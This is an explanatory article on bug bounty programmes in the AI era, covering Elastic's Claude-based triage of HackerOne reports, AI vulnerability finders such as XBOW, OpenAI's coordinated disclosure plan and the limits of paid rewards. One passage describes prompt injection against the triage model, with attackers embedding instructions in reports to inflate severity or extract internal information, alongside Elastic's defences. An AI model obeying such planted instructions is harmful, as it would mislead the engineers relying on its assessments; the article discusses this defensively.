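Elastic has tried to reduce the hours spent on each report by having Anthropic's Claude make the initial assessment after HackerOne's own AI has filtered the reports. Claude works through eight stages, which include checking whether the behaviour is a flaw, who could realistically exploit it and what access that person would already have. A second review scores the report before receiving the first result. If the report looks promising, the system tries to reproduce the attack on a temporary machine that shuts down within 30 minutes.

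Processing a typical report costs about $2. On 764 old reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. By comparison, if three-quarters of reports are invalid, a program that rejected everything would agree 75% of the time. Adjustments raised precision from 52% to 68% on a sample of 300 reports, which means engineers had rejected about a third of the reports that the improved system accepted. Elastic gives no overall rate for rejecting real flaws, the more dangerous error, but it found that the system was too strict about one common type of web flaw. Elastic sells the software that coordinates the process.

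Bounty reports are written by strangers, so a language model that triages them is open to prompt injection. An attacker could write instructions into a report to raise its severity or get the model to reveal internal information. Elastic therefore keeps the HackerOne credentials away from the model and has a person decide every case.

That decision still takes time. If the model's summary cut an engineer's work on each report from an hour to five minutes, the 1,000 reports in the worst month of the table would take 83 hours, or 3.3 hours per real flaw instead of 40. The saving would disappear if the engineer had to redo the analysis to trust the summary, and if the engineer accepted the summary without reading it, the model would be making Elastic's decisions.

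### AI that finds real flaws

The same tools that produce false reports also find real flaws. Stenberg knows of more than 100 good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections in curl, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. An AI tool from the company XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking with 285 reported vulnerabilities (NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*). XBOW checks each finding with a conventional program that gives the same result every time, rather than relying on a language model to confirm the flaw. This means the finder has to prove that the flaw exists, instead of the company that receives the report.

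OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026 although it also searches for flaws itself. In its "Defense Factory", engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes. It also plans a security sprint in which outside researchers use AI, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Outsiders can find flaws that OpenAI's own search missed. OpenAI may also suffer less from careless scanning than open-source projects do, because outsiders can't download the code behind ChatGPT and scan it.

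Finding flaws faster makes it harder to decide whom to tell first. In 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Wiz independently found the same flaw and another. The response took two months, and OpenAI turned the experience into a plan for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

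1. The software's maintainers and the finders confirm the flaw, then build a fix and test it, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get early notice so that they can prepare. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example.
3. Government agencies join the response.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers inform more distributors and operators.
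5. After the fix is released, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

The maintainers decide who hears early. They consider whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

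with ten recipients and 63% with 100. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to weigh this risk against the benefit of wide early notice. It has also asked how long the secret period should last, since attackers may soon have models nearly as good as the one that found the flaw. OpenAI expects such findings to "increase sharply", a forecast that also advertises its models.

### Limits that money does not remove

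A company can offer rewards for finding flaws but cannot require anyone to look for them. After Google raised its rewards, the share of flaws found in its most important systems grew, while the share in one of the less important groups fell significantly. Some of the gain may therefore have come at the expense of other systems. A company that needs every part of a service tested has to assign the work to employees or contractors.

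Paying for bug reports also leaves the repair to someone else. Google's Patch Rewards Program pays $100 to $15,000 for a repair that has stayed in a project for a month. Google recommends it to bug hunters while its open-source programme is closed. The program rewards repairs, which are scarcer than reports, but a maintainer still has to review each one before accepting it.

Operators who run the software themselves then have to install the fix. OpenAI's plan leaves open what to do about old versions that no longer receive updates. The company has outlined a system that would permanently scan the internet and either alert the owners of vulnerable systems or repair the systems directly. A direct repair would mean changing someone else's machine, possibly by using the flaw itself. OpenAI has asked whether governments and operators should make such repairs even on systems they own or manage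 but can no longer log in to.

A quiet programme is weak evidence that a service is secure. If ten researchers examine a feature and each has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, all ten will miss it with a probability of

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

With 50 researchers, the figure falls to 8%. A company seldom knows how many people have looked for bugs, because those who find nothing send no report. Reports may also become rarer because hunters have moved to a newer programme or the company has cut its rewards.
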